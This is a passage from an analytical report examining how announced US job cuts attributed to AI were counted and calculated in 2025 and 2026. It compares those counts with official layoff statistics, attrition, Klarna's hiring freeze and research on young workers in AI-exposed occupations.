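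CrowdStrike's statement ties the cuts to AI about as closely as Recruit's does. If Recruit's cuts are in the July count, as the arithmetic suggests, Challenger's staff probably became more willing to use the AI category in the second half of the year. The employers involved were also larger. Microsoft and Amazon each cut several times as many jobs as Workday and CrowdStrike combined. These two changes could explain most of the jump, even if employers in general did not change how they explained layoffs.

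The Amazon case is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the count simply records what employers say. On 30 October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the layoffs weren't about AI, as Axios reported in *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). Challenger published its October figures a week later, and the AI count evidently still included Amazon. Challenger's staff may have relied on a memo Jassy wrote that year, which predicted that AI agents would reduce the number of white-collar jobs. A later section considers whether Jassy's explanation was accurate.

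Employers have had reasons both to mention AI and to avoid mentioning it. Andy Challenger told CBS News that companies were under pressure to show gains after years of spending on the technology. By August 2026 his firm was warning that naming AI could please investors but drive away current and future employees.

Some executives now try to discuss AI without blaming it for layoffs. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) cites Etsy, the online marketplace, whose chief executive said 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI" but acknowledged that AI was changing the skills the company needed. Under Challenger's rule, those cuts shouldn't count as AI-attributed. But Jassy's denial apparently didn't keep Amazon's cuts out of the 2025 count.

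## How the share is calculated and how much it moves

The AI share takes one division, and Challenger publishes both numbers. When Oxford Economics issued its brief, the latest data came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report November 2025* (2025), which lists 54,694 AI-attributed cuts among the 1,170,821 that employers had announced since January:

54,694 ÷ 1,170,821 = 0.0467, or 4.7%

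The full-year figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas give a slightly lower share:

54,836 ÷ 1,206,374 = 0.04545, or 4.5%

The share fell because December added 35,553 cuts to the total and only 142 to the AI count.

### The brief's 4.5% and two press errors

Lichtenberg reported the brief's 4.5% as AI's share of job cuts for the first eleven months of 2025, although the share for those months was 4.7%. The share for the whole year was 4.5%, but Challenger didn't release the full-year data until 8 January 2026, a day after Oxford Economics issued the brief.

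The mismatch is small. Applying 4.5% to the eleven-month total gives about 52,700 cuts, 2,000 fewer than Challenger counted. Both percentages round to 5%. Employers attributed one cut in 21 to AI through November and one in 22 over the whole year.

Some press accounts give other percentages for 2025, and two of these are wrong. One is 4.9%, which would require about 59,100 AI-attributed cuts, some 4,300 more than Challenger recorded. The twelve monthly shares do average 4.9%, but that average gives December, with 35,553 cuts, the same weight as March, with 275,240. AI's share was also 4.9% in May 2023.

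The other error is to give AI's share of announced cuts as "less than 1%", which was true only until the end of June 2025. Over the full year, a share below 1% would mean fewer than 12,064 AI-attributed cuts. "Less than 1%" is correct as a share of all US layoffs.

Mixing periods can also produce the wrong share. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that employers had announced 62,075 cuts in July, and that for the year to date they had attributed 20,219 cuts to technological update and 10,375 to AI. Fortune labelled the periods correctly, but a reader who added the two year-to-date counts and divided by July's total would wrongly conclude that technology was behind 49% of cuts. The two categories accounted for 10,519 cuts in July, or 17% of the month's total, and for 30,594 of the 806,383 cuts in the year to date, or 3.8%.

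### Other ways to calculate the 2025 share

The 4.5% depends on two choices that others could reasonably make differently. It leaves out cuts that Challenger filed under technological update, the "possibly AI" category, and it keeps the DOGE cuts in the total. The total also includes 20,976 cuts at private companies and non-profit organisations that lost federal funding, which Challenger lists separately as "DOGE Downstream Impact".

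| Version of the 2025 share | Cuts counted as AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Challenger classifies the cuts | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| Adding technological update | 75,055 | 1,206,374 | 6.2% |
| Removing DOGE cuts and their downstream effects | 54,836 | 891,645 | 6.1% |
| Doing both | 75,055 | 891,645 | 8.4% |

These percentages measure different things. The 4.5% is the share of all announced US job cuts, including the federal government's, that employers directly attributed to AI, so it is the right figure for describing the Challenger tally as a whole.

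Adding technological update raises the share from 4.5% to 6.2% by including cuts that might have had a stated link to AI, however vague. The higher figure is uncertain because 20,000 of the 20,219 cuts in that category probably came from a single UPS announcement, which had several causes (see the previous section). When UPS announced another 30,000 cuts in January 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas tied them to the end of UPS's work for Amazon. Challenger filed 30,784 cuts under "Contract Loss" that month, so UPS must account for nearly all of them. If Challenger had treated the April 2025 cuts the same way, technological update would have had only 219 cuts in 2025, and adding them would have raised the AI share only to 4.6%.

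Excluding the two categories of cuts attributed to DOGE, the federal cost-cutting drive, raises AI's share from 4.5% to 6.1% (just under 6.15% before rounding). The higher figure better reflects how companies explained their cuts, because the DOGE cuts came from a single political programme that had little to do with business conditions. Excluding the government industry's 308,167 cuts instead of the two DOGE categories also gives 6.1%.

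The 8.4% share covers the same narrower group of cuts and includes the vague cases. It is the highest of the four shares and is subject to the same doubt about UPS, so it works better as an upper figure for stated links to AI than as a best estimate.

None of these versions accounts for employers who had AI in mind but gave a different reason. In 2025, each percentage point of the AI share equaled about 12,000 cuts. Employers attributed 215,003 cuts to restructuring and cost-cutting together. If AI was behind a tenth of those, counting them would have raised the share from 4.5% to 6.3%, though nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic.

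The full-year share would fall to 3.4% if Amazon's 14,000 October cuts were removed from the AI count. Challenger apparently included them even though Amazon's chief executive denied that AI was the cause. Reclassifying this one announcement would therefore change the share about as much as including or excluding the DOGE cuts.

### An uneven year

The AI share varied far more from month to month in 2025 than it does between these versions.

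| Period in 2025 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share in the period | AI share for the year to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 0 | 696,309 | 0% | 0% |
| June | 75 | 47,999 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| July | 10,300 | 62,075 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| August | 0 | 85,979 | 0% | 1.2% |
| September | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| October | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| November | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% | 4.7% |
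| December | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% | 4.5% |

All but 75 of the 54,836 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 came after June. AI's share of all cuts was 0.01% in the first half of the year and 11.9% in the second, so the annual figure averages two very different periods. Nearly all the DOGE cuts fell in the first half, which widened the gap, but without them and their downstream effects the second-half share would still have been about 12%.

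The annual share is close to one in twenty because of the October count, which comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). Through September, employers had attributed 17,375 of 946,426 cuts to AI, so the same calculation in early October would have given 1.8%, or about one in 54. Without October, the full-year share is 2.3%.

AI's share fell from 20.3% in October to 0.4% in December. This is probably because no announcement as large as Amazon's was counted under AI in December, since it's hard to believe that AI's role in employers' decisions shrank by a factor of 50 in two months. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) similarly recorded no cuts under AI or technological update that month, although AI's share was above 12% in both July and September.

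Large job-cut announcements unrelated to AI lower AI's share by raising the total. In October the warehousing industry had 47,878 cuts, almost all of them probably at UPS and attributed to cost-cutting. Without those cuts, AI's share for October would have been 29.5%.

### The share in 2026

In 2026 the share rose much higher and remained just as erratic. In the table below, the AI counts for February and September and the total for September come from subtracting the other months' figures from the year-to-date figures.

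| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 9.7% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9.2% |
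| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

AI's share of job cuts in January 2026 would have been about 22% instead of 7% if Challenger had attributed Amazon's 16,000 new cuts to AI, as it apparently did with Amazon's cuts in October 2025. The new cuts can't all be in January's AI count, which was only 7,624 for the whole country. Andy Challenger said they seemed to owe more to overhiring and removing layers of management than to AI. That may well be right, but it means the firm apparently recorded different reasons for two Amazon announcements made three months apart. If the firm had already entered 30,000 Amazon cuts in October, as the previous section said it might have, it also counted 16,000 of those jobs twice.

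Dow probably accounted for much of January's AI count. Chemical manufacturers announced 4,701 cuts, most of them at Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation.

The share rose sharply in March, when AI became the most common stated reason for job cuts. Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High* gives the count for that month, and CME Group gives a count of 21,490 for April, when technology companies accounted for 40% of all announced cuts. In May, Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 38,579 cuts to AI, the most in any month since it began using the category. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts in May for all reasons, so at least a few hundred of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. Financial technology companies announced 5,731 cuts and attributed most of them to AI.

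In June, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026), the number of job cuts attributed to AI fell by almost two-thirds. AI's share of all announced cuts fell only from 40% to 31%, because the total also dropped by more than half.

The share can be misleading on its own because it also depends on the total number of cuts. In July, Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 10,970 AI-attributed cuts, 7% more than the 10,300 in July 2025. Yet the share nearly doubled, from 16.6% to 32.8%, mainly because total cuts fell from 62,075 to 33,429, the lowest in two years.

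The share then dropped below 10% for three months. It fell in August even though companies announced large cuts. Taborda (2026), in *US Job Cuts Rise in August*, reports that makers of consumer products announced 10,057 cuts, led by Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. Challenger attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI across all industries, so at least 6,595 of the consumer-products cuts had other reasons. Restructuring was the most common reason that month, accounting for 16,173 cuts.

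Job cuts attributed to AI rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, and AI's share of all cuts rose from 3% to 28%. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that in November Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce. The insurer Allstate also cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly number on record.

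Andy Challenger said the difference in November was that companies outside technology were also citing AI. But if his firm counted the Procter & Gamble plan under AI, that plan probably accounts for most of the cuts attributed to AI that month, since consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts. November is therefore reasonable evidence that companies in older industries are citing AI, but weak evidence that the number of companies citing it rose anything like seventeenfold in a month.

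### Why the share more than quadrupled

The AI share was 4.7% from January to November 2025. In the same months of 2026 it was 20.6%, or 4.4 times as high. The share rose because job cuts attributed to AI increased while total job cuts fell.

AI-attributed cuts rose from 54,694 to 142,393, which is 2.6 times as many. All announced cuts fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510, or by 41%. Dividing by a total that is 41% smaller makes any share about 1.7 times as large. Multiplying the two effects gives the whole increase:

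2.60 × 1.69 = 4.40

The growth in AI-attributed cuts had the larger effect, but it would not have brought the share near 20% by itself. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 2026 share would have been about 12% (142,393 ÷ 1,170,821).

This calculation is slightly flawed because the total includes AI-attributed cuts. Holding the total fixed while the AI count rises assumes that other cuts fell by the same amount. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have been 1,258,520 and AI's share 11.3%. Cuts for reasons other than AI actually fell by about half, from 1,116,127 to 550,117.

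### How much the end of the DOGE cuts explains

Employers announced 478,311 fewer cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and about two-thirds of that drop came from the near-disappearance of DOGE cuts and downstream cuts. The 2025 figure included 293,753 DOGE cuts and 20,976 downstream cuts, or 314,729 together. Challenger's table for the first half of 2026 has no row for DOGE cuts and lists only 826 downstream ones.

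Counting by industry gives a slightly lower figure. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports that government cuts fell by 92%, from 308,091 a year earlier to 23,794. The drop of 284,297 is 59% of the overall decline. The two methods give different results mainly because some DOGE-related cuts were at contractors and organisations that lost funding, which belong to other industries, and because governments also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to DOGE.

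The path from the 2025 share to the 2026 share can be laid out in steps, starting with the growth in AI-attributed cuts:

| Step | AI-attributed cuts | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| Use the 2026 AI count | 142,393 | 1,170,821 | 12.2% |
| Remove DOGE cuts and their downstream effects | 142,393 | 856,092 | 16.6% |
| Use the 2026 total | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

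Removing the DOGE cuts adds about 4.5 percentage points, and the fall in other cuts adds about 4. These amounts depend on the order of the steps. Removing the DOGE cuts first would raise the 2025 share only from 4.7% to 6.4%, because fewer AI-attributed cuts would be divided by the smaller total. The final share is the same in either order, and it still more than tripled with the DOGE cuts left out of the 2025 total.

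Outside government, announced cuts fell by 22%, from 862,730 to 668,716. Retail and warehousing each had about 71,000 fewer cuts than a year earlier, together accounting for almost three-quarters of the decline. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) had put the decline at 15% through August, before the comparison included the very large total for October 2025.

Part of the drop in warehousing cuts is probably due to a change in classification. Challenger seems to have counted UPS under warehousing in 2025, but it put the company's 30,000 cuts of January 2026 under transportation. Cuts in transportation rose from 16,777 to 45,685 over the same eleven months. Reclassifying UPS makes the industry comparisons less reliable but does not affect the national AI share.

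The 2026 total is low compared with 2025, but it is only 4% below the 722,566 cuts that employers announced in the first eleven months of 2024. In May, Challenger also described 2026 as roughly even with 2024 once the federal cuts of 2025 were set aside. The 2025 total was unusually high, so AI's share that year was smaller than the same number of AI-attributed cuts would have produced in an ordinary year. The 54,694 cuts attributed to AI through November 2025 would have been 7.6% of the total for the same months of 2024.

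The choices that changed the 2025 share so much have little effect on the 2026 share. The technological update category had only 1,353 cuts in the first half of 2026, when the AI share was 22.9%. Adding those cuts and removing the 826 downstream ones raises the share to 23.3%. The same adjustments raise the share for January to November 2025 from 4.7% to 8.8%. After the adjustments, AI's 2026 share is less than three times its 2025 share, rather than almost five times.

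### The effect of the comparison period

AI-attributed cuts were up 160% in the first eleven months of 2026, which suggests steady growth. The increase came entirely from the first half of the year:

| Period | AI-attributed cuts, 2025 | AI-attributed cuts, 2026 | AI share, 2025 | AI share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 75 | 101,743 | 0.01% | 22.9% |
| July to November | 54,619 | 40,650 | 12.8% | 16.3% |

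Employers attributed 26% fewer job cuts to AI in July to November 2026 than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all cuts still rose, from 12.8% to 16.3%, because total cuts fell by 42%. The drop in AI-attributed cuts depends heavily on October 2025, which accounted for more than half of the 2025 count. Without October in either year, AI-attributed cuts rose from 23,580 to 39,385.

A twelve-month share is less affected by a single quiet or busy month than a share for a shorter period, though one very large announcement can still move it by a percentage point or more. In the twelve months from July 2025 to June 2026, employers attributed 156,504 of 905,670 cuts to AI, or 17.3%. In the twelve months to November 2026, the share was 19.6%.

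AI's share is much lower when calculated from 2023 onward. Challenger attributed 16,989 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined, which was 1.1% of all cuts announced in those years. In January 2026 the firm calculated that AI had accounted for 3% of cuts since 2023. By November the cumulative count had reached 214,218, and the same calculation gave 6.3%. These shares are slightly too low because the totals include cuts from the first four months of 2023, before Challenger listed AI as a reason.

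The count of 75 AI-attributed cuts for the first half of 2025 is the least reliable number in these comparisons. Adding the roughly 2,250 cuts at Workday and CrowdStrike, which the count left out, would raise the first-half share to only 0.3%, so those two companies alone make little difference. But if Challenger's staff became more willing to use the AI category after June, as the previous section argued, some of the growth between the two years comes from how they sorted announcements, though the published totals don't show how much.

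## How much job loss the announcements miss

Oxford Economics pointed out that the job cuts attributed to AI, about 5,000 a month, look small beside the 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month. But employers announce only a small fraction of their layoffs, and the AI figure includes only announced cuts.

### The official count of layoffs

The table compares announced job cuts with the government's estimate of layoffs and discharges, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised in March 2026.

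| Month in 2025 | Layoffs and discharges before revision | Layoffs and discharges, revised | Announced job cuts | Announced cuts as a percentage of revised layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,674,000 | 1,738,000 | 49,795 | 2.9% |
| February | 1,780,000 | 1,867,000 | 172,017 | 9.2% |
| March | 1,590,000 | 1,595,000 | 275,240 | 17.3% |
| April | 1,789,000 | 1,818,000 | 105,441 | 5.8% |
| May | 1,611,000 | 1,671,000 | 93,816 | 5.6% |
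| June | 1,796,000 | 1,843,000 | 47,999 | 2.6% |
| July | 1,787,000 | 1,772,000 | 62,075 | 3.5% |
| August | 1,725,000 | 1,832,000 | 85,979 | 4.7% |
| September | 1,781,000 | 1,816,000 | 54,064 | 3.0% |
| October | 1,850,000 | 1,891,000 | 153,074 | 8.1% |
| November | 1,701,000 | 1,660,000 | 71,321 | 4.3% |
| December | 1,762,000 | 1,666,000 | 35,553 | 2.1% |
| Total | 20,846,000 | 21,169,000 | 1,206,374 | 5.7% |

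Before the revision, only October exceeded 1.8 million, so the brief's range was reasonable when Oxford Economics published it. In the revised figures, six months exceed 1.8 million, and the monthly average is 1.76 million.

These estimates come from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces, which the bureau picks at random within groups defined by region, industry, size and ownership. Each workplace reports how many people it hired that month and how many quit, lost their jobs or left for other reasons. The bureau scales up the answers to match total US employment, adds an estimate for businesses too new to be in the sample, and adjusts for seasonal patterns.

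"Layoffs and discharges" includes people fired for cause, people temporarily laid off for more than seven days, and workers whose seasonal or short-term jobs ended. Many of the 21.2 million layoffs in 2025 therefore did not result from an employer's decision to cut its workforce. Someone who lost two jobs in the year was also counted twice. The published figures don't break layoffs down by reason, so they can't be used to count the ones caused by AI.

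The official layoffs estimate is too imprecise to reveal AI cuts on the scale of the Challenger tally, and it would have looked much the same if those cuts had doubled in 2025 or if there had been none. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*, the change between November and December 2025 would have had to reach 234,000 to be statistically significant, roughly 50 times the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts. The revision for August was 107,000, almost twice the AI count for the whole year.

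### How many layoffs employers announce

From January to November 2025, the period in the brief, employers announced about 106,000 job cuts a month and made about 1.77 million layoffs. Over the eleven months:

All announced cuts: 1,170,821 ÷ 19,503,000 = 6.0%

AI-attributed cuts: 54,694 ÷ 19,503,000 = 0.28%

The brief's range of 1.5 million to 1.8 million puts all announced cuts at 6% to 7% of job losses and AI-attributed cuts at about 0.3%.

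The Challenger tally probably captures less than 6% of layoffs. The 6% figure is based on counting every announced cut as a layoff in the same period, but some cuts come later, some never happen, and some employers meet their targets without dismissing anyone. In March 2025, employers announced more cuts than in any other month of the year, most of them in government, yet layoffs were at their lowest.

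Federal agencies evidently shrank mostly without layoffs. In October they lost 64,000 employees, twice as many as in January, but only 8,000 were laid off. Another 29,000 quit, and 27,000 left for reasons such as retirement. Removing the DOGE cuts and their downstream effects from the announced cuts lowers the 6% to 4.4%.

Whichever figure is right, more than nine in ten layoffs are outside the tally. AI's share of all US layoffs depends mainly on how often AI was the reason for those:

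AI share of all layoffs = (6% × 4.7%) + (94% × AI share of unannounced layoffs)

The table shows the result for January to November 2025 under several assumptions. All the figures assume that the reasons employers gave for announced cuts are accurate.

| Assumed AI share of unannounced layoffs | Total layoffs due to AI | AI share of all layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 110,000 | 0.6% |
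| 1% | 238,000 | 1.2% |
| 4.7%, the same as for announced cuts | 911,000 | 4.7% |
| 10% | 1,888,000 | 9.7% |

Announced cuts contribute 0.3 percentage points in every row. If AI was the reason for just three in every 1,000 unannounced layoffs, the true total was twice Challenger's count. AI's 4.7% share of announced cuts in Challenger's figures is therefore compatible with about 55,000 AI layoffs nationally or with close to a million.

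AI's share of unannounced layoffs in 2025 was probably well below 4.7%. These layoffs include most of the firings for cause and the seasonal jobs that ended, and they are spread across industries where AI could do little of the work. In January and the last three months of 2025, construction, leisure and hospitality together accounted for 24% of all layoffs. Information, finance and insurance, where far more of the work happens on a screen, accounted for 4%. But a share of zero isn't believable, because it would mean that employers announced every layoff they made because of AI.

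A rough comparison suggests that AI-attributed cuts were closer to a tenth of layoffs in technology than to 0.3%, their share of all layoffs. About 51,000 of the AI-attributed cuts in 2025 were in technology, or 4,250 a month. Employers in the official "information" industry, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies, made about 36,000 layoffs a month in the same four months. The two categories differ, however, and official statistics probably count much of Amazon in other industries.

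### Layoffs at small employers

Many unannounced layoffs happen at small employers. An accountancy practice that dismisses its only bookkeeper, for example, is unlikely to announce it. In those four months of 2025, workplaces with fewer than 50 employees made 47% of all private-sector layoffs, and workplaces with 1,000 or more made 8%. The figures count each workplace separately, so a supermarket chain's 40-person branch counts as small. Big companies' share is therefore higher than 8%, though many of their layoffs are also individual dismissals that nobody announces.

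AI may well have caused a smaller share of layoffs at small employers than at large ones in 2025. If software saves every clerk a tenth of the working day, a company with 500 clerks could do the same work with 450. An office with three clerks would save only three-tenths of one job, and its manager would probably find the clerks something else to do. Large companies can also afford to build AI into their own systems, which a plumbing firm or a café has little reason to do.

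There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A small business can subscribe to a finished product in an afternoon, and if only one employee does the task the product does, that person's whole job is at risk. The owner also has little reason to mention AI in public, because there are no shareholders to impress. On balance the first set of reasons seems stronger, because many small workplaces are restaurants, shops and building firms, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

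Most of the announced job cuts attributed to AI probably came from a few very large companies, so they are not a sound basis for judging whether AI's effect on jobs at millions of small employers was large or negligible.

### Job losses without a layoff

Even a perfect count of layoffs would miss jobs lost through attrition. In 2025, 38.0 million US workers quit and another 3.5 million left for reasons such as retirement, disability or a transfer, nearly twice the number laid off in total. If employers had left one in a thousand of those positions unfilled because of AI, about 41,500 jobs would have disappeared, three-quarters as many as the year's AI-attributed cuts. A growing company may also use AI to avoid creating new jobs, which would not appear in counts of layoffs or departures.

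A company's use of AI can also lead to job losses at another company. Suppose Harrow Freight, the invented company from earlier sections, ends its contract with a call centre because a chatbot now answers its customers' questions. Harrow cuts none of its own jobs, but the call centre dismisses 30 agents. The official survey counts those layoffs at the call centre. Challenger's staff may never hear of them, and if they do, they would naturally list them under "Contract Loss". Neither count includes freelancers who lose Harrow's business, because they are on no one's payroll.

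Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said companies generally cut vendors and outside services before their own staff in uncertain times. The firm recorded 74,796 job cuts in 2025 at service companies such as cleaning, staffing and outsourcing firms, up 68% from 2024. Across all industries, it attributed 16,797 cuts to lost contracts. He blamed the economic climate for the service companies' cuts and didn't mention AI, but the tally doesn't show why clients ended those contracts.

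Hiring figures aren't clearly a better measure of AI's effect than the announcements, because most of the drop in hiring in 2025 could have come from workers staying in their jobs. US employers made 63.0 million hires that year, 1.5 million fewer than in 2024. That drop is 27 times the year's count of job cuts attributed to AI, but quits also fell by 1.3 million, so employers had fewer empty positions to fill.

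Challenger, Gray & Christmas also counts announced hiring plans, but these are a poor guide to a hiring freeze. Employers announced 507,647 planned hires in 2025, less than 1% of the hires they made, and nearly three-quarters of the planned hires were for seasonal jobs. Planned hires fell 34% from the year before, while actual hires fell about 2%. In the first eleven months of 2026, according to Challenger, hiring plans were up 36%.

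### Klarna's hiring freeze

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is a well-known example of an employer using attrition in this way. In 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, stopped recruiting for all roles except engineering. With ChatGPT, he said, "we need fewer people to do the same thing" (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024 he told Bloomberg Television that headcount had fallen by 22% to 3,500 since the company stopped hiring a year earlier, mostly through attrition (Fortune, 2024). He later said, "we're simply not recruiting, which means that we can avoid doing layoffs" (HRreview, *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*).

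The arithmetic is plausible. Allwork.Space (2025) reports from Klarna's share prospectus that the company had 5,527 employees in December 2022 and later 3,422, and that 15% to 20% of staff left each year. It dates the lower figure to the end of 2023, but the end of 2024 fits better with the 3,500 that Siemiatkowski gave that December. At the higher rate of attrition, two years without any hiring would produce almost exactly this fall:

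5,527 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3,537

At 15% a year the company would still have had about 4,000 people, so attrition may not have accounted for all of it.

However, AI can't explain the whole decline. According to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, Klarna shrank from around 7,000 people in 2022 to 3,000 through both layoffs and attrition. It was already down to 5,527 by December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so more than a third of the fall came too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023, although it had begun to influence recruitment. HRreview's headline is therefore wrong about layoffs and overstates AI's role.

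Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs. He told a podcast that about 20% of staff leave each year, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would shrink from 3,000 people to 1,920 in two years. It could therefore replace roughly half of those who leave and still have a third fewer jobs by 2030.

The Challenger tally covers US-based employers, so it doesn't include Klarna. A US company with the same plan would add to the tally only if its managers announced a target.

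### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

A hiring freeze does the most harm to people looking for their first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined this group using records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees at these firms. The researchers matched job titles to occupations, then sorted the occupations into five groups by published ratings of how much of the work a language model could affect.

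Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. The researchers combine the two changes into one figure:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their less-exposed peers, though it had not fallen by 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The study found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

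The gap came from a divergence in hiring rates, which is the most important point for AI's share of job cuts. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, whether by quitting or being dismissed, and this decline was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young people to make way for AI, departures from the most exposed occupations should have risen relative to the least exposed.

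This can happen without a single AI-attributed cut. A hypothetical insurer employs 100 claims assistants aged 22 to 25. Each year 30 of them quit, win promotion or turn 26, and it normally hires 30 replacements. One year it hires only 19 because software now reads the simpler claims, so it ends the year with 89 young assistants, a fall of 11%. It has dismissed nobody, so it has no job cuts to announce. Eleven applicants who would otherwise have been hired miss out, and they have no way of knowing it.

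The timing of the two measures also shows that they are barely related. The gap was already 15% in data up to July 2025, but Challenger had attributed just 75 job cuts to AI in the first half of that year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues' study of California unemployment insurance claims, which found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in AI-exposed jobs. If the pattern holds elsewhere, AI accounts for some unannounced layoffs, even if most of its effect comes through hiring.

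### Whether AI caused the gap

The payroll study doesn't establish that AI was responsible, and its authors call their results descriptive. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Other researchers have pointed to remote work, which may make employers less willing to hire beginners, and to the damage the pandemic did to education.

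Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for other differences between the occupations. This version uses firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points lower |
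| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower, not statistically significant |

Interest rates make almost no difference in the study, although its measure of sensitivity to them relies mostly on goods-producing industries and may miss their effect on office work. Remote work explains a little, but a study by Lambert and Schindler that used online professional profiles and job postings found that it explained much more.

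Education is the most serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. The data can't show whether graduates' jobs have suffered because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, or because the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. In the first case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and in the second the smaller figure is the better one.

Exposed occupations also began falling behind in mid-2020, before ChatGPT existed. They had done unusually well early in the pandemic, so part of the later decline could be a return to normal. The researchers reply that these occupations were back to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. That is good evidence against explaining the later decline as the end of a temporary boom, but it doesn't rule out other lasting changes.

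The gap also may not be this large outside ADP's clients, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where changes to the survey's weights may explain part of the difference. Some young people may also have found work at small firms that the payroll sample doesn't cover.

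The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which supports the case that AI is a cause. Employment of young people has not followed the same pattern in occupations where people use AI mainly to assist their own work. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that difference. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK. Large employers have therefore likely been hiring fewer young people for exposed office jobs, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. The number of jobs this amounts to nationally is unknown.

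More recent figures don't suggest a general hiring freeze in these fields. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services led US job openings in October 2026. The overall openings rate was 4.6%, the highest since May 2024 and up from 4.0% in December 2025. Hiring held steady, though, and the official openings figures aren't broken down by age, so they can't show whether employers wanted beginners or experienced workers.

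## Whether the stated reason is the real cause

An employer that names AI as the reason for a job cut may be right, overconfident or dishonest. AI caused the cut if the employer would have cut fewer jobs, or none, without AI.

Calder Stores, the invented retailer from an earlier section, cut 1,000 jobs and gave weak sales, a head-office restructuring and AI as its reasons. If it would have cut 700 of those jobs without AI, then AI caused the other 300 cuts. Unless Challenger's staff split the entry, they will wrongly attribute either all 1,000 cuts to AI or none.

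"Without AI" here means that nobody has the technology, not just that Calder hasn't bought it. A company can lose jobs because its customers or competitors use AI.

### Four things an employer may mean

Employers who say they are cutting jobs because of AI can mean quite different things. All the examples below except Chegg come from The Irish Times.

| What the employer means | Example | What happens to the work |
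|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Salesforce, 4,000 customer-support jobs | Software does much of it |
| Managers expect AI to do the work | Block, 4,000 jobs | Remaining staff do it, with tools that are still improving |
| The company wants the money for AI | Atlassian, 1,600 jobs | Other staff take it on, or it stops |
| AI has damaged the company's market | Chegg, 45% of its workforce | There is less of it to do |

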